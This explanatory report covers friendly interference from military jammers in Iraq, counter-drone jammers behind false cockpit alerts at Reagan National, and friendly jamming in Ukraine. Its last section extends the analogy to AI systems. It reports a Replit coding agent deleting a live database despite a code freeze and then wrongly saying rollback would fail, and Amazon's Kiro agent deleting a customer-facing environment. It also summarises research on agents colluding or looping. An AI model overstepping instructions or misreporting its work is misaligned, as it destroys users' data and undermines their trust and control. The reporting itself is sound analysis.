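The Army was also training its own experts. In October 2006 General Cody started a three-week course at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, for soldiers in battalions and smaller units, and a six-week course at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, for those at brigade level and above. The Army planned to replace most of the Navy advisers with soldiers by March 2008, Kruzel reported. Every soldier was also to learn some basics about jammers.

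Electronic warfare officers look after the jammers, and spectrum managers assign frequencies to the radios. The Army made spectrum management a military specialty, which let it identify trained people and send them to the units that needed them. The spectrum managers' course grew from 10 weeks to 11 and added material on electronic warfare and jammers. According to Urgent Communications, each brigade combat team had a post for one spectrum manager, and the Army was considering a second.

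### The planning software

One person could not keep track of a brigade's transmitters by hand. Bob Shields, who ran the spectrum branch at the Army's communications laboratory, said a brigade's area could contain "thousands and thousands" of them, including phones and radar. He said in AFCEA's *Spectrum Management System Deploying to Afghanistan* that preparing a mission's frequency requests could take days or weeks, and that software could cut this to hours.

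The software was the Coalition Joint Spectrum Management Planning Tool. Work started in May 2006, and that September the laboratory gave Lockheed Martin (2006) a development contract worth up to $5.2 million. Poe, Shaw and colleagues (2008), in *Optimal Spectrum Planning and Management with Coalition Joint Spectrum Management Planning Tool*, explain how it worked:

1. A planner enters the units, their radios and jammers, and their routes.
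2. A simulator moves the vehicles across a map and calculates how strongly each transmitter reaches each receiver, allowing for terrain and antennas.
3. The software records the worst moment for every pair of transmitter and receiver.
4. It draws a network in which each point is a group of radios sharing a channel, and a line joins any two groups that could interfere.
5. It assigns frequencies so that no two joined groups conflict, changing as few existing assignments as possible.

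For the third step, the software calculates

severity = max (P − L + G − T)

Here P is the transmitter's power, L the path loss, G the antenna gain and T the level at which interference starts to harm the receiver, all in decibels. A result above zero means a possible conflict. Suppose a jammer's power is 30 dB above a milliwatt, the antenna gain is zero, and the receiver's threshold is 110 dB below a milliwatt. When the convoy passes the receiver, the path loss is 90 dB and the severity is 50 dB. An hour later the path loss is 150 dB and the severity is −10 dB, but the software keeps the 50 dB value.

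Mathematicians call the fifth step graph colouring, with frequencies as the colours. Finding the best assignment takes too long for a large force, so the software uses a shortcut. It starts with the groups that matter most to the commander or are hardest to place, and gives each group a frequency that none of its neighbours has taken.

The simulator could check millions of pairs in a few minutes. A team doing two physical trials a day, five days a week, would need about 1,900 years to test one million. But the simulator's results depended on the quality of its data. Officials had hoped to ship the first laptops in June 2007, but they needed more time to catalogue the signals of US equipment and of known civilian transmitters in Baghdad. Scheduling conflicts reportedly caused a second delay before a panel approved 24 laptops for Iraq on 30 August, according to Nextgov's *New spectrum management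 tools en route to Baghdad* (2007).

Nineteen soldiers and Marines tried the software in Fallujah and Baghdad that October and had little use for it, according to Inside Defense, which obtained the test reports. An evaluation in 2009 had a similar result. Shields said the software met all its functional requirements but "was just too difficult to use". The Army's Forces Command and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) stopped providing the data links the software needed, and 183 systems sat idle.

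The laboratory then rebuilt the software around the way spectrum managers already worked. The Army's test command assessed the new version at Fort Bliss, Texas, and judged it "operationally effective and suitable". By the time the Army began sending it to divisions bound for Afghanistan, American troops had left Iraq. DISA took over the software in April 2014 and announced a newer planning program for all the services in 2025 (DISA, 2025). It is unclear whether the new program replaced the older software.

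The planning tool therefore did little to reduce interference during the years when it was most needed. Any improvement in Iraq came mainly from people doing the planning themselves and from better jammers.

### A jamming model without friendly radios

In the developers' account, the planning tool mostly treated the jammers' frequencies as fixed and moved the radios. Major Jeffrey Dayton, an Army officer at the Naval Postgraduate School, worked on the other half of the problem, which was choosing what the jammers should block. Dayton (2009), in *Risk of Using Past to Predict Future*, asked how a jammer with limited power should divide it among channels. His model minimises the expected damage from bombs:

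minimise Σ qᵢ dᵢ (1 − Zᵢ), subject to Σ Wⱼ ≤ t

For each trigger i, q is the share of attacks that use it and d is the damage it does. Z is 1 if the jammer blocks the trigger and 0 otherwise. W is the power on each channel j, and t is the total power available.

Dayton's model leaves out friendly radios. It has no extra penalty for jamming the convoy's own channel, so its best solution may well block the convoy's radios. To prevent this, Dayton would have needed to add a penalty for every friendly channel that the jammer disrupts. Suppose blocking a trigger prevented 2 units of expected damage, but losing the radio on the same channel did 3 units of harm. The jammer should then leave that channel alone, but Dayton's model would jam it whenever there was power to spare.

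Dayton was studying a different weakness, which was that commanders in Iraq chose jammer settings largely from records of recent attacks. He compared this method with choosing settings at random according to game theory. In his simulations, a force that relied on records of 10 attacks expected 82 percent less damage than the game-theory result but suffered 28 percent more. With records of 160 attacks, it suffered less than 2 percent more.

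Random jammer settings would be harder for an enemy to predict, but the spectrum manager would have to keep radios off every frequency the jammer might use, or learn each new setting in time to move the radios to other frequencies.

Dayton recommended that later models of reactive jammers account for background radio traffic, since a crowded city might need different settings from an empty desert. Dayton's analysis was careful, but it still left out the radios in the jammer's own convoy, three years after the Navy specialists arrived in Baghdad. As a master's thesis, it does not show how the Pentagon chose its settings.

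### JCREW 3.3

The Navy's long-term plan was to replace separate jammers with a single family, JCREW 3.3. The jammers in Iraq and Afghanistan protected people on foot, vehicles or fixed sites, but no system protected all three, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy awards Northrop Grumman JCREW 3.3 development contract*. The Navy paid the defence company Northrop Grumman $28 million to continue developing what it called a "System of Systems", a set of jammers built to work together. Jammers with a common design can share a timetable and a list of friendly signals, which would help prevent another loop like the one between Green and Red.

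Unlike CREW 3.2, another planned jammer, JCREW 3.3 reached production. The Naval Sea Systems Command approved production in late 2014 and renamed the system JCREW I1B1. The first full-rate production contract was worth $58 million, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Awards Northrop Grumman $58 Million Contract For First Full Rate Production*. Seapower later reported that the Navy had as many sets as it required.

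Defense One's *US is buying new version of counter-IED jammer* (2024) reported that the US Air Force and Australia also use JCREW 3.3, and that the Navy ordered another $42.7 million of engineering and support in February 2024. The system was a success as a purchase, but it came too late for the convoys in Iraq, and it never became the one jammer for all the services because the Army kept Duke. No public test shows how well radios work beside JCREW 3.3.

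### Claims that the problem was solved

On 8 March 2007, General Wallace told reporters that placing Navy specialists in the Army battalions that needed them had "certainly solved the problem" of jammers disrupting communications in Iraq, at least "for the present". He offered no measurements, but he had recently visited the Middle East and had heard no complaints about the jammers.

The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because soldiers may not have mentioned radio trouble to a visiting four-star general, and crews who left their jammers off had no interference to report. But Wallace acknowledged that crews did leave them off, so he was not denying the problem. The specialists also gave their battalions a practical way to reduce the interference.

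Two months earlier, the Navy was still asking industry for a device that would let jammers and radios work together. This request is consistent with Wallace's account, because his solution needed a trained person in every battalion, whereas a device could stay on the vehicle after that person went home. The Navy also wanted the device to protect more than voice radios.

Later statements about radios are harder to reconcile with his claim. In September 2007 Nextgov reported that jammers still made friendly communications equipment useless, but the article described the problem in general and cited no new incident. In November 2008 Poe and colleagues listed an "inability to mitigate the effects" of jammers on other friendly systems among the lessons of recent operations. They were building software to fix this problem, so they had a reason to stress it, but they also knew it well.

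Colonel Buckhout told AFCEA in an interview that she considered the interference largely resolved. According to the article, some friendly communications were still vulnerable, and the services' electronic warfare activities did not always work well together. In Afghanistan, only selected battalions had an electronic warfare officer, and each officer worked alone.

Jammers still interfered with drones. In 2008 Commander William Guarini, who led a Navy river squadron, said that jammers in his convoys "really degrade our range" when his sailors flew a small drone called Silver Fox, and that they then had trouble recovering it. In *U.S. Struggles with 'Electronic Fratricide' in Afghanistan*, Hodge (2009) cited Guarini's complaint and a more alarming report from Bagram, the main US air base in Afghanistan.

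Army officials complained at an electronic warfare convention that 200 systems at Bagram could not communicate with one another, Aviation Week reported. Hodge, writing for *Wired*, blamed the problem on jammers and other equipment interfering with radio signals, but the passage he quoted from Aviation Week does not give a cause. The systems could equally have used incompatible radios or data formats, which would have kept them from connecting even without interference. Convoy jammers are also unlikely to explain a lasting failure of 200 systems, because they leave the base with their convoys, although many permanent transmitters operating together could have contributed.

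The Bagram report therefore does not refute Wallace, who was talking about battalions in Iraq almost three years earlier, and it may not describe interference. Guarini did complain of interference, but with a drone, which planning for voice radios would not necessarily protect. The accounts of radio interference do conflict. In March 2007 Wallace thought the problem was solved, but the software's developers still listed it as unsolved 20 months later. They could both be right if interference had eased in battalions with a good specialist and continued elsewhere.

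In August 2014, the U.S. Army's *Spectrum Management* still said soldiers had to choose between protection from bombs and being able to communicate. The article was promoting the planning software, so it may have been describing an old problem in the present tense.

Engineers could have settled much of this with a simple test of a radio's range with the jammer off, with it on, and with it on after a specialist had replanned the frequencies. No such before-and-after results are public for any of the remedies, nor are the Naval Research Laboratory's simulation results for real equipment. The assessment at Fort Bliss judged whether the planning software was effective and suitable for soldiers to use, and Shields gave no figure for how many radio links it had saved.

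## Counter-drone jammers and the same interference

Counter-drone jammers work on the same principle as Warlock, but they block a drone's command link or satellite navigation instead of a bomb's trigger signal. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) includes the radars, communications and GPS of passing airliners among the equipment at risk.

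Hills and buildings weaken a jammer's signal to radios on the ground along a road, but there is usually nothing between a jammer that transmits upwards and an airliner on its approach. The crew also has no way of knowing that a jammer is on.

### False collision alerts at Reagan National

On 1 March 2025, pilots landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received urgent warnings about aircraft that were not there. The warnings came from the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), an airliner's last defence against collision when controllers and pilots have both missed the danger. TCAS sends out radio queries, which nearby aircraft answer automatically, and uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and closing speed. If it predicts a collision, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend.

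One Republic Airways crew had an alert at about 1,200 feet, less than two minutes before landing at a typical rate of descent, according to AirlineGeeks' *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. In a letter of 14 April, House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) reported ten false advisories and three abandoned landings in the first week of March, involving both Coast Guard and commercial aircraft. They cited a briefing by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator.

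No aircraft collided, but a pilot who obeys a false advisory leaves the planned path and may come closer to a real aircraft. A crew that has had several false alerts may also hesitate to act on a true one. An Army helicopter and an airliner had collided near the same airport on 29 January, killing 67 people.

Officials disagreed about who had caused the alerts. At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, blamed the Secret Service and the Navy for improperly testing counter-drone equipment. He said the Navy had apparently used the same band as TCAS, although the FAA had warned both agencies against it because of the risk of interference. Chris Rocheleau, the FAA's acting head, replied, "Yes, sir, that's correct," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*. Shepardson (2025) attributed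 the finding to both the FAA and Cruz in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*.

In their letter, the Democrats mainly blamed the Secret Service, which they said had activated its own system at a nearby Defense Department site. They said the FAA had approved the system for a specific range of frequencies, with filters to keep its signal out of neighbouring bands. The Secret Service had allegedly agreed to these limits, then operated the system outside them without telling the FAA it was switching the system on.

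The Secret Service denied testing any counter-drone system in the capital region on 1 March. That does not necessarily contradict the Democrats, who asked whether the system had been running as a test or in response to a possible drone, but it is harder to reconcile with Cruz's account. Most of the evidence against the Secret Service comes from the FAA, which had an interest in showing that it had done its job. But a Republican senator and two Democratic representatives reported that the FAA had stated its conditions beforehand, and Rocheleau confirmed the warning in public.

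How the interference reached TCAS is also unclear. Cruz referred to the "same spectrum band", Fortune (2025) to a similar frequency, and the Democrats stressed the missing or inadequate protection for neighbouring bands. The system may therefore have transmitted on frequencies that TCAS uses, or its signal may have spilled into them. None of these accounts explains why the receivers reported aircraft that did not exist instead of missing real ones.

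The Department of Homeland Security, the Secret Service's parent department, opened an internal investigation. The Democrats asked whether it had checked all its counter-drone systems against their frequency and filter requirements, and whether the FAA had passed the lessons on to other operators. They asked for answers by 21 April. No findings from the investigation have come to light, so it is hard to tell what the Secret Service itself changed.

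### Friendly jamming in Ukraine

Jammers in Iraq disrupted a modest number of friendly drones, but in Ukraine both armies depend on drones and jam them on a huge scale. Dimko Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian drone operator, told Baker of Business Insider that there might be more than 60 drones over a single mile of the front. A Ukrainian jammer had recently cut his unit's connection to one of its own drones.

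He blamed the overlap in frequencies between Ukraine's Shark, a large reconnaissance drone, and Russia's Zala. "When friendly EW [electronic warfare] tries to jam Zala, it also jams Shark," he said. Ukrainian crews use the Shark to find targets such as artillery convoys, so jamming a Zala can also protect the Russian guns the Shark was looking for.

Fear makes the problem worse. Infantry often cannot tell whose drone is overhead and may have only moments to decide. According to Zhluktenko, frightened soldiers sometimes select every frequency their jammer offers. If 60 drones were spread evenly over 20 channels and half were friendly, jamming one channel would cut off one or two friendly drones on average, and jamming every channel would cut off all 30.

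Russian forces also jam their own drones. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian drones, estimated that about half are lost this way before they reach Ukrainian positions, and he blamed poor coordination between drone operators and jammer crews. His comments appear in Ukrainian News' *Every second russian drone falls due to action of "friendly" EW systems*, which summarises a Forbes article.

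By contrast, Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala (2024), in *Jamming*, a *New York Times* report from the front, described poor coordination as a Ukrainian weakness. According to adamfoxie's *Electronic Warfare Reshapes Ukraine’s Battles* (2024), which appears to be a repost of the same article, Russia's more centralised forces coordinated their flights, so they could jam Ukrainian drones without jamming their own.

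Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, give Bendett some support. They found that Russia had at least one major jamming system for roughly every 10 km of front, and that these systems "tend not to try and deconflict their effects" (Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*). The accounts may describe different units or different months. Some Russian jammer crews probably coordinated well, but a secondhand estimate is not enough evidence that the army as a whole lost half its drones.

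RUSI also put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones a month, but that figure covers every cause, and there is no known estimate of the share lost to Ukrainian jammers. Such an estimate would be hard to make. Near the town of Kreminna, Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala watched an operator's video blur and then go black. They attributed it to Russian jamming, but the screen would have looked much the same if a Ukrainian jammer had been responsible. To tell the two apart, someone would have to compare the time and place of each loss with a log of friendly jamming.

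According to New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic*, Russian jamming pods on jets also interfered with other jets' radars, and ground jammers interfered with army communications. Russian commanders had to choose between jamming the Ukrainians and leading their own troops. American patrol leaders had faced a similar choice in Iraq.

The main remedy is for neighbouring units to agree on which frequencies each will jam. A Ukrainian jammer operator told Ukrinform's *Electronic Warfare* that "we need to agree on who suppresses which frequency", because Ukrainian drones were in the sky too. Drone crews also try to coordinate their flights. But when Ukrainian and Russian drones use the same frequency, units can only agree on when to jam it. If three friendly drones an hour each needed ten minutes to cross a jammer's area, the jammer would have to leave their frequency clear for half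 of every hour, and Russian drones could use it then too.

Local agreements are also hard to maintain when units obtain their own equipment. Private groups have funded and supplied part of Ukraine's drone force, and each unit tries out new models, so a jammer crew may not know which frequencies neighbouring units are currently using. In July 2025 Ukraine appointed a commander of its drone forces and assigned him to create a single electronic system to plan and coordinate all the country's drones, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. To prevent friendly jamming, that system would also have to show jammer crews when and where the drones were flying, and on which frequencies.

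Dragoman's *The “Waiters” Are Everywhere, Trench Electronic Warfare and Mortars Are Dying Out*, a translated Ukrainian article, reports that jammers at the front have been losing their usefulness. If units use fewer jammers as a result, friendly interference may decline even if coordination doesn't improve.

### Compared with Iraq

The table compares both cases with Warlock's interference with friendly radios in Iraq.

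| | Warlock in Iraq | Reagan National | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone consult those affected? | No public sign of it before the first jammers went out | Yes, the FAA, which set conditions | Sometimes, through agreements between neighbouring units |
| Was a joint test possible? | Yes, with one jammer and a few radios | Yes, away from the airport | For known pairs, but equipment changes too quickly to test them all |
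| How long did discovery take? | About a year until the reported test | Days until the first news report, and less than four weeks until officials publicly named a cause | Seconds to notice a lost link, but the cause may never be known |

The interference at Reagan National happened despite consultation. The FAA had identified the danger and set limits, which it says the operator ignored. The remedy was to have someone check the settings and filters before switching the system on, which required no new engineering.

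The interference was discovered faster mainly because of how aviation reports and investigates problems. Pilots report resolution advisories to controllers, and ten near one airport in a week stand out. The FAA could then analyse the radio spectrum and trace the source without relying on the agency that had caused the interference. A Humvee crew in Iraq had no comparable office to call, and radios fail for many ordinary reasons, so a failure caused by a jammer would stand out less.

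More testing would help less in Ukraine than it would have in Iraq, because crews already know that jamming a Zala can disable a Shark. They lack up-to-date information about what neighbouring units are flying and jamming.

### Lasers, closed airspace and the rules of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon and the FAA clashed over whether the military needed the regulator's consent to use new counter-drone lasers. Federal law requires the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA, but the agencies disagreed for months about whether that meant getting permission, Demirjian reported in *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace*. This was not a case of electronic fratricide, because a laser damages a drone with heat and does not jam radios.

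The Pentagon and the Transportation Department had discussed the tests near Fort Bliss, Texas, for months, according to CBS News' *Airspace closure followed spat over drone-related tests and party balloon shoot-down*. They had scheduled meetings on safety, but Pentagon officials wanted to start sooner and argued that they had already met the legal requirements. The Pentagon lent a laser to Customs and Border Protection, whose officers fired it on 9 February at what they thought were cartel drones and hit a metallic party balloon. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reported that the officers had not coordinated with the FAA.

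The next night FAA administrator Bryan Bedford closed the airspace over El Paso up to 18,000 feet. He did not alert the White House, the Pentagon or Homeland Security first, so by then neither side was consulting the other. The closure stopped all flights, including medical evacuations. Bedford had planned for it to last ten days but lifted it within hours under pressure from the White House. On 26 February soldiers used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to Customs and Border Protection, and the FAA closed another area, around Fort Hancock.

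The Pentagon and the FAA then tested the laser together. The Los Angeles Times' *After airspace snafus, Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests* (2026) reported plans for a weekend of trials in early March at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, to address the FAA's safety concerns. On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that, with proper controls, the laser did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". The agreement allowed pre-approved use under defined conditions, and Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) expected this to reduce emergency closures.

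As with Warlock, the laser was used before the decisive test, but this time the trials followed within about four weeks of the balloon incident. The FAA's approval is still hard to assess. Its statement did not make clear whether the laser itself was harmless to aircraft or was safe only in the way the military used it. But an unnamed agency official told Demirjian that even a direct hit on an airliner would carry minimal risk. Some members of Congress suspected that the Pentagon had pressed the FAA to agree.

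Testing a laser for civil use is also simpler than testing a jammer. A laser beam affects what lies along its path, while a jammer's signal spreads out and affects each kind of receiver differently. A jammer that passes its tests at one airport may still interfere with different equipment at another.

Meanwhile, more people were gaining authority to use counter-drone equipment. A Pentagon policy announced on 10 February let commanders act beyond their base fences. In July the Justice and Homeland Security departments issued an interim rule for state and local police covering training, authorised technologies, spectrum coordination, airspace approval and real-time notice to air traffic controllers, according to *Security Policy Alert* (2026) from AAAE, an association of airport executives. Real-time notice would let a controller immediately link a burst of false alerts to a jammer. But in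 March 2025 the Secret Service was already required to notify the FAA, and the FAA says it did not.

On 9 November 2026, five departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, announced a broader agreement to coordinate technical requirements, field tests and data sharing. They also agreed to consider the requirements of the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates civilian use of the spectrum, while new systems were still in development (MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*). In principle, engineers could find a conflict like the one at Reagan National before anyone bought the equipment.

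The FAA will assess each proposed system and recommend ways to reduce its risks. If it considers these insufficient, it can take its own measures, including closing airspace. The departments did not publish the text, so it is unclear whether the FAA can also forbid a system. If it cannot, its strongest remedy is to close airspace, as Bedford did in El Paso. That burdens passengers and airlines, while the operator can keep using the equipment.

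The departments' public description of the agreement concerns aircraft and other users of the airspace. Soldiers' radios fall under the Pentagon's own compatibility rules, so a jammer that blocked a nearby platoon's radios could still pass the FAA's review if it didn't interfere with aircraft.

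## AI agents and crawlers on services built for people

Like a jammer, an AI system can do its job and still disrupt something its makers never examined. AI companies' crawlers slow websites for human readers, and volunteers lose evenings to bug reports written by language models. Coding agents, which write and change software, have damaged databases and services that customers were using.

### Crawlers on Wikimedia and open-source servers

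A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically, usually by following links. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s, and AI companies now use them to collect training material. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), who work at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that demand for its content had grown significantly since the beginning of 2024, especially for its 144 million images, videos and other files. The bandwidth used for downloading multimedia rose by 50 percent, which the foundation attributed to AI crawlers, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers*.

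Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reported that bots accounted for 65 percent of the Wikimedia Foundation's most expensive traffic but only about 35 percent of its pageviews. By those figures, a bot pageview generated on average about 3.4 times as much of that traffic as a human one.

The difference comes from caching. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in caches, which can serve most readers without the main data centre. In slides presented to the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, the foundation explained that crawlers visit any address, including pages that few people read. The main data centre may have to answer every request from a crawler that opens 1,000 obscure articles, while the cache can answer nearly all the requests from 1,000 people who open the same article.

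Sites that host open-source software have a similar problem, because a crawler can request every saved version of every file. A project with 1,000 files and 10,000 versions could have 10 million such pages. Drew DeVault, the founder of the code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that he was spending 20 to 100 percent of his working time in any given week fending off crawlers.

Operators can't easily tell crawlers from people. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* described bots that imitate human visitors to avoid detection, and a surge of apparent readers from Brazil in May 2025 that turned out to be bots. The foundation's 35 percent figure counts only recognised bots, so it may be too low.

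In March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) reported that the foundation was blocking or throttling about 25 percent of all automated requests, up to billions a day, because they came from crawlers that broke its rules. This figure measures enforcement, so it doesn't show whether the load has grown or shrunk since 2025. But the foundation still called the load "unsustainable" in its notice of new limits that month, copied in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026).

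In October 2026, the foundation said that AI agents it attributed to OpenAI had made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). The agents had also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, a public tool for searching Wikimedia's database of facts. Some tried and failed to use a Wikimedia note-taking tool to fetch data from other websites.

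The foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial failure of the query service in May. During the failure, half of outside queries timed out and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). The foundation itself attributed the traffic to OpenAI. The public statement came almost five months after the failure, a much longer delay than officials needed to name a cause for the false alerts at Reagan National.

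### Machine-written bug reports at curl

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. From April 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws in it, a scheme known as a bug bounty. The bounty paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and works on it full-time.

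In 2025 the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from over 15 percent to less than 5 percent. About a fifth of the submissions in the first half of the year were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for reports in which a language model described flaws that did not exist. He suspected that AI had also misled the people who sent in other incorrect reports.

Three or four of the security team's seven members spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. When eight reports arrived in one week, they took the team between 12 and 96 hours. Some of the volunteers had only about three hours a week for curl. Even at the minimum of 1.5 hours a report, the team had to spend 10 hours to find one real vulnerability when 15 percent of reports were genuine, and 30 hours when 5 percent were.

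Polished reports took the longest to reject because the team had to study the code first. Stenberg had warned in 2024 that enough "good crap" could amount to a denial of service, a term that normally means an attack that overloads a computer with requests.

He first tried to make reporters say whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning them didn't help much either, because they could open new accounts. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

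Stenberg suspected that money had attracted the bad reports. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties but saw no comparable rise over the same year, so money can't be the whole explanation. curl may have been an easier target because it is so widely used and its code is public, though the other projects' code is public too.

The project changed its reporting system twice in early 2026, and the slop stopped in March. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) found that almost every report now involved AI, but most were very good. Ending the bounty may have put off people looking for easy money, and newer AI models may also have become better at finding flaws. In an informal poll, more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend, which suggests that better models account for much of the change.

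Accurate reports did not reduce the workload. The table shows how the volume changed.

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | About 6 a month | 15.4% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Not given |

If the team receives one report a day and 15 percent are real, it has to fix four or five vulnerabilities a month instead of one. It has to patch each one, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

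The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. Stenberg (2026) reported that they rested and caught up on neglected work, and that no emergency followed. But a pause like this has the same drawback as switching off a jammer to use the radio. If somebody had found a dangerous flaw that month, the project would have refused that report too.

In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's automated scanner to find and report a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The curl team shortened its release cycle by two weeks to fix it, along with 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Without machine-written reports, fewer of curl's maintainers would be overworked, but the software would probably have more undiscovered vulnerabilities, some of which attackers could find with the same tools.

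From 26 October the project moved less serious reports to a public page, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. He said the policy was "entirely triggered" by the number of reports.

### Coding agents on live systems

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was running a 12-day trial of Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live production database despite a "code freeze", an instruction to make no changes. The agent then told him that rolling back to an earlier copy would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

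Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility and wrote that such a deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan changes but not make them. According to NDTV, Masad also promised a refund and an investigation.

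These remedies suggest that the agent had more access than its task needed. Programmers have long kept test data apart from live data so that a mistake in one can't destroy the other. Replit could have found that this separation was missing before release by giving the agent a dummy production database, declaring a code freeze, and checking whether the agent could still delete anything.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an interruption in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Standard's summary, *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. The newspaper also reported at least one other outage involving Amazon's AI tools.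 Amazon gave a very different explanation for the December interruption.

Amazon called the first event a user error and denied that the second had happened. By its account, somebody had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions for a user or program. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not)" or through a manual action.

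The accounts of the first event are mostly compatible. The interruption could have lasted 13 hours and still affected few people, and both a wrong permission and a bad decision could have contributed to it. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with a narrower role, and the wide role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair. Gizmodo conceded that a person could have made the same mistake, but pointed out that an agent had made this one.

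Amazon's remedy was to require a second person's review before anyone gets access to production systems. This guards against bad judgement as well as wrong settings, so it also shows that permissions were not the only concern. The dispute over the second outage is harder to settle, because the evidence consists of anonymous sources and a flat denial from a company with a stake in the matter.

### Agents that set each other off

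*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In conflict, agents have different goals and each pursues its own at the others' expense. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, such as when pricing programs together keep prices high.

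The Warlock Green and Warlock Red jammers would count as a case of miscoordination, because both were meant to stop bombs. Crawlers competing for a website's limited capacity are closer to conflict, since each company gains from its own downloads while the website and its readers bear most of the burden. In the Wikimedia case, the clearest candidate for collusion is that some agents wrote notes about their tasks in a shared tool, but the foundation found no evidence that other agents had used these notes to coordinate.

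Hammond and colleagues also list conditions that make such failures more likely. One is what they call destabilising dynamics, which includes feedback loops, like the one that disabled the two Warlocks, in which each agent reacts to the previous agent's action.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind. The study's AI agents had email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands, and 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with them, often trying to make them misbehave. In one of the study's 11 cases, a researcher set two agents to relay each other's messages. The exchange continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

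That is a small amount of text for nine days, so this loop cost little to run. A pair of agents that could order goods or start other programs might do more damage in the same time. The study shows that such loops can occur, but not how often they occur in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for failures and had no comparison group.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team in 180 configurations, keeping the tools and computing budgets the same. Teams did much better on some tasks that they could divide up, but every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than single agents on tasks in which each step depended on the one before. By the researchers' measure, agents working without any contact amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent coordinated the work.

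The experiment has limited bearing on Wikimedia or curl, because someone designed its teams to work together. Agents from different companies that meet on a public website usually have no coordinator, so the results may understate the difficulty there.

A slower loop already runs through the curl project. When it announces a set of fixes, researchers feed them to AI models to look for similar mistakes, and send in what they find. The project fixes those flaws and announces the fixes, which attracts more searches. If each fix leads on average to r further fixes, one original flaw eventually leads to

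1 / (1 − r)

fixes in total, as long as r is less than 1. At r = 0.5 the total is 2, and at r = 0.9 it is 10. At 1 or more, the work never ends. Nobody has published a value for curl, and r should fall as the remaining flaws become rarer. The loop also does some good, which the Warlocks' did not, because each turn removes a real flaw. But it runs at the speed of the models, and the maintainers have to keep up.

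### Identification, rate limits and shared rules

Warlock Green jammed Warlock Red partly because nothing marked Red's signal as friendly. Websites have a similar problem with automated visitors. The Wikimedia Foundation points out that readers, contributors, responsible bots and abusive bots all use the same access points, so it has to tell them apart before it can give people priority.

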